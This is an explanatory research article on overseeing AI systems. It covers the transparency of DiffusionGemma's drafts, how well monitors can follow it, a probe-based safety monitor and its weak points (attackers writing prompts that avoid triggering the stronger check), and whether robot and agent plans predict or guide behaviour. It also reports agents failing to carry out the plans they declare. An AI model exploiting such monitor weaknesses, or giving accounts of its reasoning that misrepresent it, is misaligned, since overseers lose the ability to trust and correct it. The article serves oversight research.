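The next step is to mark the points where a person could read the intermediate result. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through any of those points. Since there are many ways to carry out the same computation, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. If a model makes $T$ denoising passes of depth $D$, its opaque serial depth is roughly $T\times D$ when nobody can read the drafts and $D$ when somebody can.

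Engels and colleagues calculated this depth for DiffusionGemma. With 48 passes and unreadable drafts, it was 608,016, or 28.6 times the matching Gemma 4 model's 21,235. With readable drafts, it fell to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The highest figure is a worst case, because a typical run stops after 12 to 16 passes and would have about a third of that depth. All three numbers are upper bounds from an automatic calculator that also counts a sorting step that adds no real depth, so the ratios are a better guide than the absolute numbers.

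The fall from 28.6 to 1.1 comes entirely from counting the drafts as readable. To check whether this was justified, the researchers restricted the information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so the unlikely tokens carried no information of their own. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science, whether the researchers kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3% or only the eight most likely tokens.

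The researchers then checked whether the likely tokens would make sense to a reader, using 800 prompts from real conversations. They counted a token as understandable if it, or a token close to it in meaning, appeared in the final text within ten places of the same position. More than 85% of tokens with a probability above 3% passed, even in the first few drafts, but many of the top eight tokens did not. Late in the process, the model is often nearly certain of one token, so the other seven are little more than noise, though the researchers could not rule out that they carry some information.

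This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need hidden information to do well on these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the unrestricted model doesn't use such information, and an average score could hide particular problems where the restriction does harm. An overseer would also want to see the tokens with no counterpart in the final text. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a post about the study, suggests that these may be guesses at a different meaning for the sentence or steps in the model's reasoning.

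*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which DiffusionGemma still has a high depth. A point in the computation counts as readable only if the model first learned to imitate human-understandable material there and its developers have not since added other kinds of output. LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models that carry only tokens from one pass to the next, meet this standard, but DiffusionGemma's vectors do not. The restricted version would probably fail too, because it still carries forward a weighted mixture of tokens, which is unlike anything in ordinary text.

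The disagreement is partly about purpose. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that developers can apply before they train a model, so theirs ignores later tests. They also expect interpretability methods like these to work less well as models grow. Their standard is therefore safer for choosing a design, but the test results are more useful to someone already overseeing DiffusionGemma.

### What the final text leaves out

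Someone can read and understand every draft and still not know why one led to the next. Engels and colleagues use "variable transparency" to mean that the individual drafts are readable, and "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the process can be reconstructed from them. Two of their examples show what someone who reads only the final text can miss.

DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told to give its answer before its reasoning. At pass 3, its predictions were split about evenly between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. By pass 4, the leading answer was 9. Over the next three passes, the model filled in the square roots of 400 and 800 further down the canvas, and the answer at the top changed to 8. This is correct, because only the squares of 21 to 28 lie between 400 and 800, and an answer of 9 would include 400 itself.

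The drafts show that the correct answer, 8, appeared only once the reasoning was in place. The final text puts the answer first, so someone who read only that might suspect that the model had written the explanation to fit. Drafts could also reveal the opposite case, in which the answer settles in a single pass and the explanation takes many more. In some runs, the model settled on a wrong answer before its reasoning had settled, and did not correct it.

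In the other example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and replace the final digit of any number ending in 3 with "Gold". Suppose the sequence is 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, where each term after the first two is the sum of the previous two. The correct output is 2, 1, Gold, 4, 7, but the model needs the 3 to work out the 4 and the 7. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

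The squares answer omits only the order in which its parts appeared, but the Gold answer omits a number that the model apparently used. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary, but they inferred this from watching the drafts and did not report removing the 3 to see whether the later terms went wrong. The replacement also failed in some runs, where "Gold" remained the second or third most likely token and never appeared in the text.

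The researchers looked for interesting examples and did not measure how common such cases are. Across many coding prompts, though, they saw the model tend to settle the main logic before the comments and variable names that come earlier in the code. They also looked for drafts that held two sequences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing case. In the squares example, the competing versions differed mainly in whether the answer took up one digit or two. The researchers still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than models that write from left to right.

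A motion planner could in principle lose information the same way. An early draft might include a point above the table that helps shape the rest of the route, and a later pass might smooth that point away. A collision check wouldn't need the point, since the hand would never go there, but it would be a clue for someone trying to explain the route.

### Is the finished text still enough for a monitor?

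Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor performed when it read the finished responses of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, including their written reasoning but not the drafts. In some tasks, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect the effect on the model's reasoning. In others, the monitor had to find signs of a theorem that the model must have used. The two models were about equally monitorable. Only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison, mostly because in the others at least one model barely reacted to the change in the prompt.

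Two confounders make this result hard to interpret, and nobody has measured the size of either effect. First, most of DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, and the program finishes each canvas before it starts the next. The earlier canvases are then fixed, readable text, much like an ordinary chain of thought. The comparison did not isolate the reasoning within a single canvas, where the two models differ most, and this probably made DiffusionGemma look more monitorable. Second, DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter than Gemma's, which probably made it look less monitorable, because earlier research had found longer reasoning easier to monitor.

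The point about canvases applies roughly to robots too. A robot that replans after every two actions gives its overseer a finished plan every two steps. If it plans fifty actions at once and executes them all, it makes more of its decisions within one round of denoising, so an overseer who reads only finished plans sees less of how the robot arrived at its behaviour.

### D²-Monitor: when a safety probe stays close to its boundary

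*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the denoising passes without reading the drafts. The monitor classifies users' prompts to diffusion language models as harmful or harmless. At each pass, a simple linear probe scores the model's internal activations, averaged over the whole text. The sign of the score gives the classification, and its size, the margin, is the distance from the probe's decision boundary. A score close to zero means that the classification could easily have been the opposite.

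With $d_s$ for the score at pass $s$ and $S$ for the number of passes, the monitor counts the passes with a margin smaller than a threshold $\tau$:

$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|d_s|<\tau\,\big]$$

If the count is no higher than a limit $\lambda$, the simple probe decides by majority vote over all the passes. If it is higher, the monitor hands the case to a stronger probe, which reads the stretch from the first of the counted passes to the last. Here is an invented example with eight passes, $\tau=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$:

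| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Counted | | | yes | yes | yes | | yes | |

The count is 4, so the stronger probe takes over and reads passes 3 to 7, including pass 6.

Liu and colleagues call the counted passes hesitation steps, but the count measures how close the probe is to changing its verdict, not whether the model is indecisive. When they instead counted passes in which the model was uncertain about its tokens, the count was a worse indicator of the probe's mistakes.

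The accuracy measure was F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. In one comparison, the simple probe scored about 30 points lower on prompts with the most hesitation steps than on prompts with none. Many of these harder prompts were attacks designed to get past safety checks. Such attacks made up 47% of one dataset, but 67% to 89% of the prompts with the most hesitation steps.

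The full monitor scored 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than the best of eight alternatives across four models and two datasets. The best alternative also read all the passes in every case, so the gain comes from how the full monitor uses them. Reading all the passes also tends to help a simpler monitor. A linear probe that averaged the activations over all passes beat one that read only the last pass in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, and lost the eighth by 0.5. The intermediate passes seem to contain a modest amount of safety information that the last one lacks.

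The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar data. For one of the models, a version trained on the target dataset scored about 90, while versions trained on a different dataset scored 73 to 75. Llama Guard, a separate language model that reads the prompt itself, scored 80 after the same change of dataset. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write prompts that keep the count low, so that the stronger probe is never run on them.

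Applying this to the mug robot would take more work, because the monitor evaluates the user's request, not the system's planned actions. Engineers would need examples of safe and unsafe plans to train a probe on the planner's activations. They could also run an ordinary check, such as the distance between the hand and the stove, on every draft and count the close calls. Ten passes would give only ten readings, and the earliest might come from drafts that are misleading averages, like the path through the sugar bowl.

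### Choosing which drafts to log

Drafts of a small action plan take little storage. With ten passes, the mug robot's drafts come to 560 numbers per plan. If the robot takes ten actions a second and replans after every two, a log of all the drafts grows by about 40 megabytes an hour. Text drafts also take little storage, but they give a monitor much more to read. With 12 passes, a canvas has 3,072 tokens to check instead of 256, even if the log keeps only one token per position. Engels and colleagues point out that this would make monitoring take considerably more compute. Predicted video takes more storage, and every logged draft may need decoding.

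An overseer could choose what to keep as follows:

1. Write down the property to monitor. If it concerns only what the next few actions will do, log the finished plan and leave out the drafts.
2. Find out everything that the program passes from one denoising pass to the next, and save it in a form that someone can read. For actions, save the network's estimate of the finished plan as well as the noisy numbers. For text, save every token above a probability threshold. The most likely token alone would have hidden the split between one-digit and two-digit answers in the squares example.
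3. Log every pass for a set of trial runs where the true answer is known, such as whether the arm passed over the stove. Compare how well a monitor does with the finished plan alone and with the drafts added. If the drafts don't help, stop logging them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar test of whether an intermediate state is readable at all, which is to see whether someone can answer questions about the system from that state.
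4. If the drafts do help, find out which ones. The first may be surprisingly informative. When Engels and colleagues asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, DiffusionGemma predicted after one pass that its answer would end by about the 55th token, and the answer came to 50. Other good candidates are drafts where the answer or route changes, drafts where a safety check comes close to its threshold, and drafts with a confident prediction that later vanishes, like the 3 in the Gold example.
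5. Keep all the drafts for a random sample of runs, since any rule for selecting them will miss problems that nobody expected. For the remaining runs, save the inputs, the model version and the random seed (the number that determines the random draws), so that an engineer can regenerate the drafts after an incident. Try this on a few runs first, because small differences in computer arithmetic can make a rerun diverge from the original.

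## Test whether the plan predicts what the system will do

An overseer who has logged the mug robot's plans can compare them with what the robot then did. Since many actions are easy to guess without the plan, the test has to measure how much the plan improves a forecast.

### How to run the test

1. Record a few hundred complete runs without stepping in, since stepping in changes the behaviour that the plan should predict. Save the camera images, the instruction, every plan and every executed action.
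2. Hold out some of the runs for scoring, and split the data by whole runs. Two moments a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so a predictor trained on one would get the other nearly for free. If the robot will work in unfamiliar kitchens, hold out whole kitchens.
3. Train two predictors of the same design on the remaining runs. Both see the images, the instruction and the recent actions, but only one sees the plan. Make the one without the plan as strong as possible, because a weak one makes the plan look more useful than it is.
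4. Score each distance into the future separately. For the mug robot, leave out the first two actions, which it executes unchanged, and score $a_{t+2|t}$ to $a_{t+7|t}$. Hand positions never match exactly, so choose a tolerance, such as two centimetres.
5. Score the events that matter as well, such as whether the hand passes over the stove within eight steps.

If $A_i$ is the share of correct predictions $i$ steps ahead, the gain from the plan at that distance is

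$$G_i=\frac{A_i^{\text{with plan}}-A_i^{\text{without plan}}}{1-A_i^{\text{without plan}}}$$

This is Mayne and colleagues' measure for language models' explanations, applied to one distance at a time. A gain of 1 means the plan removed all the predictor's errors, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative gain means the predictor did worse with the plan than without it.

As a control, Mayne and colleagues also replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. They found that the model's own explanation helped the predictor more, even when the other model was stronger. An overseer could run the same control on plans by giving the predictor a plan that another planner made for the same scene. If that plan helps just as much, the robot's own plan contains a sensible guess about the task but little that is specific to this robot.

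Accuracy can be misleading when the event being predicted is rare. Suppose a robot's hand passes over the stove after one plan in a thousand. A predictor that always answers "no" is then right 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that the plan shows nine out of ten real passes, but in 1% of the other cases it shows a pass that the robot later revises away. Ten thousand plans would produce about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. An overseer should therefore count missed events and false alarms separately, or use an F1 score.

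### Predicting the next five moves in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues were the first to compare different kinds of agent in this way. They trained three copies of each of four types of agent to play Sokoban, each for 25 million moves. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly. MuZero follows a search procedure that engineers designed, while Thinker learns how to use its world model. The DRC plans implicitly, and IMPALA is an ordinary agent that shows no sign of planning.

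The researchers then recorded 50,000 moves from each agent to train the predictors and another 10,000 to test them. A predictor received the board and the agent's current move, and predicted the next five moves. The prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In a separate task, it predicted whether the agent would step on the blue tile within five moves. Each agent always took its most probable move, so random choices could not cause prediction errors.

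| Agent | What the predictor saw in addition | Predicting all five moves | Predicting the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The line of play its search visited most | Rose from 40% to 87% | Clearly better |
| Thinker | All the lines of play it simulated, and a summary of the search | Rose by a similar amount | Clearly better |
| DRC | Its hidden activations at every internal step | Moderately better | No better |
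| IMPALA | The activations of its last convolutional layer | Moderately better | No better |

Giving the predictor MuZero's plan removed 78% of its errors. This is impressive because MuZero searches again before every move, and each new search can overturn the old plan. However, scoring all five moves together makes the contrast look larger. If the moves were equally hard to predict and the errors independent, a score of 40% would correspond to 83% accuracy on each move, and 87% to 97% accuracy.

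The improvement for the DRC and IMPALA is harder to interpret. Their activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that a predictor can learn from more easily. IMPALA benefited too, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is unrelated to planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with the Sokoban study, later helped to explain the DRC's result. The DRC stores its plan by square, not by time step. From its activations, small probes could predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. The best of these probes had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.94 out of 1 for each direction, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for probes that saw only the board. Probes for "the action in $n$ steps", with $n$ from 1 to 10, did only slightly better than probes that saw only the board. The DRC's activations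 show where it will push the boxes but not when, so a test that requires the next five moves in order underrates its plan. An overseer should match the test to the form in which the system stores its plan.

Even a well-decoded plan can change. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a level in which the probe first showed a DRC agent planning to push one box down and to the right. The agent later revised that plan, so a prediction based on the first reading would have been wrong.

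### Simulating the agent instead of reading its plan

An overseer can also forecast behaviour by running a copy of the agent in a simulator. For the mug robot, the simulator would predict the camera image after two actions and pass it to the robot's planner. The planner would produce a new plan, the simulator would carry out the first two actions of that plan, and the cycle would repeat. This forecast includes later replanning, which the robot's current stored plan does not show.

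Chung and colleagues tried this with the DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model for each agent, ran the agent in it for five moves and gave the result to the predictor. The predictor did very well on both the moves and the blue tile, and scored higher than predictors that read MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model was close to perfect, so the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one.

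The researchers simulated the two agents without explicit plans and read the plans of the two that had them, so this doesn't show that simulation beats plan reading for the same agent. Some agents may be easier to predict than others. The researchers didn't simulate the explicit planners because a planner looks ahead at every simulated move, so the world model would have had to stay accurate for ten moves to forecast five.

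They then made an accurate world model hard to learn in three ways:

| Change | What the world model got wrong |
|---|---|
| They shrank its main layers to a quarter of their width | It pushed a box through a wall and left out the blue tile |
| The game ignored the agent's move 25% of the time | The agent gradually faded from the predicted pictures |
| The game displayed the agent up to one square from its true position | The agent vanished from the predicted pictures |

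Accuracy on the five moves generally fell less for plan reading than for simulation. A planner can still choose sensible moves with a poor world model, as long as the model estimates rewards well enough. A simulated agent has to react to the pictures, and a picture with no agent in it is unlike anything in its training. Neither method was consistently better for the blue tile, since knowing the moves doesn't help much if the world model no longer shows the tile.

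There is less evidence from these harder tests, because the researchers trained one agent of each type per test instead of three. Still, their explanation for the difference would apply to other systems. An accurate simulator can show where the robot will change its plan, but if the simulator is inaccurate, the stored plan is a safer guide to the robot's next few actions.

### How well do simulators predict real robots?

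In 2024, Chung and colleagues doubted that simulation would suit systems that see through cameras, because the world model has to generate everything the system sees. Video models have since made such simulation possible for short tasks. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues ran eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy inside a Google DeepMind video model and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. On ordinary tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

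The simulator also revealed some dangerous behaviour in advance. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. When the researchers staged these scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. They reported examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many dangers the simulator would miss. Each run lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

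*RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real evaluations of robot policies. This is a good reason to use a simulator to choose between policies, but a weaker reason to trust its forecast of a single run, because errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and the simulator wrongly predicts failure for 13 of the successes and success for 13 of the failures. It will predict the success rate exactly but be wrong about 26 runs.

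Accuracy on single runs seems to be much lower. *WorldLine* (2026) gave several simulators a starting image and a sequence of robot actions, and had a vision-language model judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded. The best simulator was right 74% of the time, and the next four scored between 71% and 73%. Some of the errors may be the judge's. But the simulators had an advantage, because they received the actions in advance and did not have to run the robot's policy on their own imperfect images.

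*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, uses the term "outcome preservation" for whether a simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. Simulators often fail by showing a success that would not have happened. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to the baseline simulators' results predicted a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, because the simulators showed failed grasps as completed tasks. The paper's own simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator understated success instead, so an overseer has to measure the bias of the simulator in use.

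Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, tested simulators over longer runs. They recorded real robots for about two minutes at a time, including many failed attempts, and gave each simulator the first image and the full sequence of actions. The score, out of 100, combines whether the simulator predicted the right outcomes, put the arm and objects in the right places, and made them look right. The best simulator on the main robot scored 74 over the first 30 seconds and 63 over complete runs. Another, Cosmos 3, fell from 54 to 27.

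A simulator that predicted the arm's path well did not necessarily predict the outcome well. On runs in which a policy controlled the robot, the best simulator scored 79 for the positions of the arm and objects, while an older simulator, IRASim, scored 52. For outcomes, the best simulator scored 57 and IRASim scored 62, a difference within the margin of error. An overseer who wants to know whether the mug will end up on the shelf should test predictions about the mug, because a simulator that scores well on the arm may not predict the mug as well.

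### How accuracy falls with distance

Suppose each step of a plan has an independent 97% chance of surviving replanning. This is close to the rate that MuZero's 87% implies. All of the first five steps will then survive 86% of the time, but all of the first twenty will survive only 54% of the time. Small differences in the rate for one step matter a great deal in longer plans:

| Chance that one step survives | All of 5 steps | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 40 |
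|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Real plans won't follow this table exactly. If the mug robot decides to pass the sugar bowl on the other side, several steps change together. When changes cluster like this, more plans stay fully intact than the table shows for the same average rate. But distant steps go through more rounds of replanning. The mug robot replaces its plan for step 2 once, at time 2, before acting on it, but it replaces its plan for step 7 three times, at times 2, 4 and 6. An overseer should therefore measure accuracy at every distance of interest rather than extrapolate from the first few steps.

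Language agents' written plans seem to lose accuracy faster. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* had three language models write a plan and then choose one action at a time with the plan in view. A plan counted as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, with any number of extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept 12% to 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they kept 42% to 68%.

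The next table gives the results for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The middle column was calculated from the one before it, assuming that every additional step carries the same risk.

| Model | Kept, plans of 4–5 steps | Expected for 6–7 steps at the same risk per step | Kept, plans of 6–7 steps | Kept, plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 24% | 21% | 0% |
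| Qwen3.6 | 37% | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 50% | 36% | 5% | 0% |

For two of the three models, the share of plans kept fell much faster than it would if the risk were constant, possibly because agents write longer plans for harder tasks, where more goes wrong. The percentages are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed only weakly about which plans the agent had kept (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic checker agreed with them about as weakly.

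These figures measure how often the agents kept to their plans. An agent that skips one step out of seven counts as having broken its plan, but an overseer could still learn a good deal from the other six steps. The study did not include a predictor without access to the plan, so it did not measure how much the plans would improve a forecast.

Developers can make a written plan more predictive by having a program enforce it. The same study tested executors that guarantee the order of steps by giving the model one planned step at a time. On ALFWorld, agents held to a fixed plan this way finished all of it in only 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching the step limit. An overseer could therefore rely on the order of the steps, but not on the agent completing them all.

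An overseer also cannot tell from the quality of a plan whether the task will succeed. A language model rated how well the ALFWorld plans suited the task, and the correlation between its ratings and success was at most 0.18.

Users can also supply the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so developers shouldn't impose one just to make an agent easier to predict. The study measured how closely the agent followed a plan it was given, which may differ from how closely an agent follows its own.

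### Comparing the imagined future with what happened

If a plan includes predicted images, an overseer can test those too. *Is the Future Compatible?* calls the match between predicted and real observations action-state consistency, and measures it as

$$c_t=\exp\!\big(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+h},\,\hat{o}_{t+h|t})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the real image, both in compressed form, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the error grows. Comparing compressed images makes the score less sensitive to small differences between pixels.

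This comparison is fair only if the robot executed the planned actions. If the mug robot replans after two steps and goes around the sugar bowl the other way, the image at step 8 will differ from the one it first predicted, even if that prediction was right for the original route. For a robot that replans after two steps, the overseer should compare images only up to step 2 of each plan.

The researchers tested the joint-prediction model Cosmos-Policy and the inverse-dynamics model LingBot-VA on simulated manipulation tasks. Because some tasks are harder to predict than others, they measured each run's score in standard deviations from the average for its task. Across all tasks combined, successful runs scored higher than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA.

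They also measured how well the score separated successes from failures, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, but the researchers calculated it only for tasks where successes had higher average scores than failures, leaving out those where the relationship was absent or reversed. If the scores for all tasks followed bell curves of equal width, the gaps of 0.76 and 0.99 would correspond to AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.76. These rough estimates are a better guide to a new task, because an overseer won't know in advance whether successes on that task tend to score higher.

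The score is also available only after the robot has acted, and the researchers averaged it over the whole run. An AUC of 0.88 therefore describes how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones once they are finished. It doesn't show that an overseer could have spotted the failures early enough to prevent them.

The researchers also tried a substitute that needs no real image, so it can be used before the robot acts. The model generates eight candidate plans, the program averages their predicted images, and the robot executes the plan whose prediction is closest to the average. Success rose from 90.2% to 93.0% with LingBot-VA. With Cosmos-Policy, it rose only from 66.6% to 67.3%, or about eight more successes in 1,200 trials. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share.

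### Background collapse

In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs had higher consistency scores than successful ones. The researchers found that in many of these failures the robot had stalled and the model was predicting a nearly motionless scene, which they call background collapse. This prediction is easy to make, and it is correct when the robot is stuck.

Suppose a stalled scene has a prediction error of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its score is $e^{-0.05}$, or 0.95. A successful run in which the arm and the mug both move is harder to predict. If its error is 2, its score is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, so an overseer who ranked the two runs by consistency would place the stalled run above the successful one.

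The measurements fit this explanation. The more a scene changed, the lower its consistency tended to be, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. In the misleading tasks, change dropped sharply late in failed runs. In some runs, the robot had stopped because the policy treated an unfinished task as complete. In others, the object had left the camera's view.

The simplest safeguard is to record how much the scene really changed and show it next to the score. An overseer could also ask how much better the prediction was than a forecast that the scene would stay exactly as it is. With $k$ for the number of steps the robot executes from each plan, this measure is

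$$1-\frac{d(o_{t+k},\,\hat{o}_{t+k|t})}{d(o_{t+k},\,o_t)}$$

Here are the two runs again, with invented figures for the amount of change:

| Run | Prediction error | Real change in the scene | Consistency | Improvement on a still image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled, failed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Moving, successful | 2 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The ranking is now correct. *Is the Future Compatible?* did not test this measure, and the measure becomes unstable when the scene barely changes, because the program then divides by almost zero. Such cases need a separate label, such as "no movement". The task determines whether a lack of movement is a problem, since a robot that has already put the mug on the shelf should be still.

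Another option is to score only the parts of the image that matter. Duan and colleagues compared the arm and the objects it was handling, and left out the background. This part of their score did not change when they corrupted only the background of a predicted video, but it fell steadily as they corrupted the arm and objects. A large, static kitchen would therefore no longer raise the score. But a motionless arm next to a motionless mug is still easy to predict, so the overseer would also need the record of movement.

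### What a good score allows an overseer to say

For MuZero, the overseer could say, "On new Sokoban levels, seeing the agent's plan raised the average chance of predicting its next five moves from 40% to 87%." These figures are averages over three MuZero agents trained in the same way, and they apply only to predictions of five moves on levels like those in the test. A claim about the mug robot should likewise name the software version, the kitchens and tasks, how far ahead the predictions go, and the accuracy without the plan.

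The claim can also become outdated as the system learns. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent kept learning in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, while a world model predicted the result of each of its actions. When the researchers left the world model unchanged, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 81% to 68% as the agent's behaviour changed. A world model that they kept updating was right 84% to 86% of the time. The fixed model also predicted only about half of the steps that ended a run, compared with about three quarters for the updated one. If engineers retrain the mug robot, the overseer should repeat the test rather than rely on the old score.

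A plan's average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it predicts rare dangers. Suppose the held-out runs include 60 passes over the stove and the plan showed every one in advance. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate for such passes could still be as high as 5%. With only six passes, it could be almost 40%. The overseer may have to stage dangerous situations, with a cold stove, to collect enough of them.

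High accuracy also doesn't show that the robot acts on its plan, as G0.5 illustrates. An overseer can use such a plan to forecast what the robot will do under familiar conditions, but should not count on stopping the robot by changing the plan unless tests have shown that altering the plan changes what the robot does.

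## Test whether the actions depend on the plan

An overseer who sees that the mug robot is about to reach over the stove might edit its plan so that it takes another route. The edit helps only if the robot then moves differently.

### Why a plan can predict behaviour without guiding it

The plan and the behaviour may have a common cause. When the owner asks for the mug on the shelf, the request shapes both the predicted video and the movement of the arm. The two will usually agree even if the part of the network that moves the arm doesn't use the video. G0.5, the robot model that writes down which hand it will use, seems to work largely this way.

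A log also can't show whether the plan or the action came first. Suppose a robot passes the sugar bowl on the left in 70% of runs and on the right in 30%, and its predicted video always shows the correct side. The network might generate the video first and work out the movement from it, or it might choose the movement first and generate a video to match. The log would be the same in both cases. *Forward Dynamics Models* describes robot models that work the second way. The branch that predicts the future takes the action branch's internal features as input, but the action branch has no access to the predicted future. Editing the video would therefore not change the robot's movement, even if the video is an accurate forecast.

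Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a related result. Let $c$ stand for the instruction and everything the robot has seen and done so far, $y$ for an imagined future and $a$ for the actions. For any model that imagines a future and then acts on it, there is a policy that imagines nothing and behaves identically:

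$$\pi(a\mid c)=\int p(y\mid c)\,p(a\mid c,y)\,dy$$

In the example, this policy goes left 70% of the time. Imagining a future may still make the task easier to learn, but no one can tell from the robot's movements alone whether it imagines one. Yu contrasts such models with planners that predict the result of each candidate action and choose the best action. In those planners, the predictions determine the action by design.

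The first two stored actions in the mug robot's plan need no test, because the program sends them to the arm and changing them changes the motion. The effect of editing the other six depends on the design. If the program deletes them before it replans, editing them does nothing. Under real-time chunking, the old plan influences the new one, so an edit to step 3 would affect the new plan strongly and an edit to step 7 would barely affect it. Finding out whether the actions depend on the imagined future or any written plan does require an experiment.

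### Three ways to test dependence

The most direct test is to edit the plan. The overseer restores a saved moment, changes the plan, keeps the camera image, instruction and random seed the same, and checks whether the actions follow the change. The actions have to change in the way the edit specifies, because an edit can also disturb the robot without steering it. This happened in the G0.5 experiment, where the edit stalled some of the reaches but redirected none. With only 35 reaches, the true rate of redirection could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. A random edit of the same size is a good control because it shows how much any disturbance would change the behaviour.

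In the 2025 study of emergent planning in Sokoban networks, which used such a control, editing the plans hidden in the agents' activations changed their behaviour far more reliably than random edits did. The hidden plans therefore influence the agents' behaviour as well as predict it. An overseer can run an edit test on a plan that the system never writes down, provided someone has first found where the network stores it.

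Another test is to remove the plan. If the robot moves the same way without it, the robot didn't need it. If the robot does worse, that may only be because the network was never trained without a plan. Engineers can avoid this problem by training a second model without a plan, but comparing the two models shows whether a robot of this kind needs a plan and doesn't show whether the first robot uses the one it has.

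The third test holds the situation fixed and varies the plan, using only plans that the robot could have produced itself. Since the mug robot's planner sometimes goes left and sometimes right, the overseer can collect predicted videos of both kinds from the same camera image. The overseer then takes moments when the robot would go left, gives the action part a video of the right-hand route, and counts how often the arm goes right. As a control, the overseer repeats this with a different video of the left-hand route. If $r_{\text{other}}$ and $r_{\text{same}}$ are the shares of trials in which the arm goes right, the dependence on the video is

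$$F=\frac{r_{\text{other}}-r_{\text{same}}}{1-r_{\text{same}}}$$

For example, if the arm goes right in 80% of trials with the right-hand video and in 10% with the second left-hand video, $F$ is 0.78. A value of 1 means the arm always follows the video, and 0 means the video's route makes no difference.

If a model generates its video and actions together, the program has to replace the video at every denoising pass with the substitute, noised to the matching level, and let the model generate the actions alongside it.

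### Inverse-dynamics models depend heavily on the future

In an inverse-dynamics model, the second stage works out its actions from the predicted future, so the actions depend on that prediction to some extent by design. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, measured how much the choice of future matters. They trained an inverse-dynamics model called AoE on 9,637 hours of robot data to infer, from two images and the robot's current state, the movement that leads from one image to the other. They then froze AoE and changed only the source of the future images, on tasks that were not in its training data. Cosmos and WAN2.2, in the last two rows of the table, are video generators, and RoboTwin is a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

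| What the robot followed | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AoE's actions from recorded images | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| AoE's actions from Cosmos's predicted images | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| AoE's actions from WAN2.2's predicted images | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Success depended almost entirely on which images AoE received. Even with fifty attempts at each LIBERO task, the generators succeeded at least once on only about 5% of the tasks.

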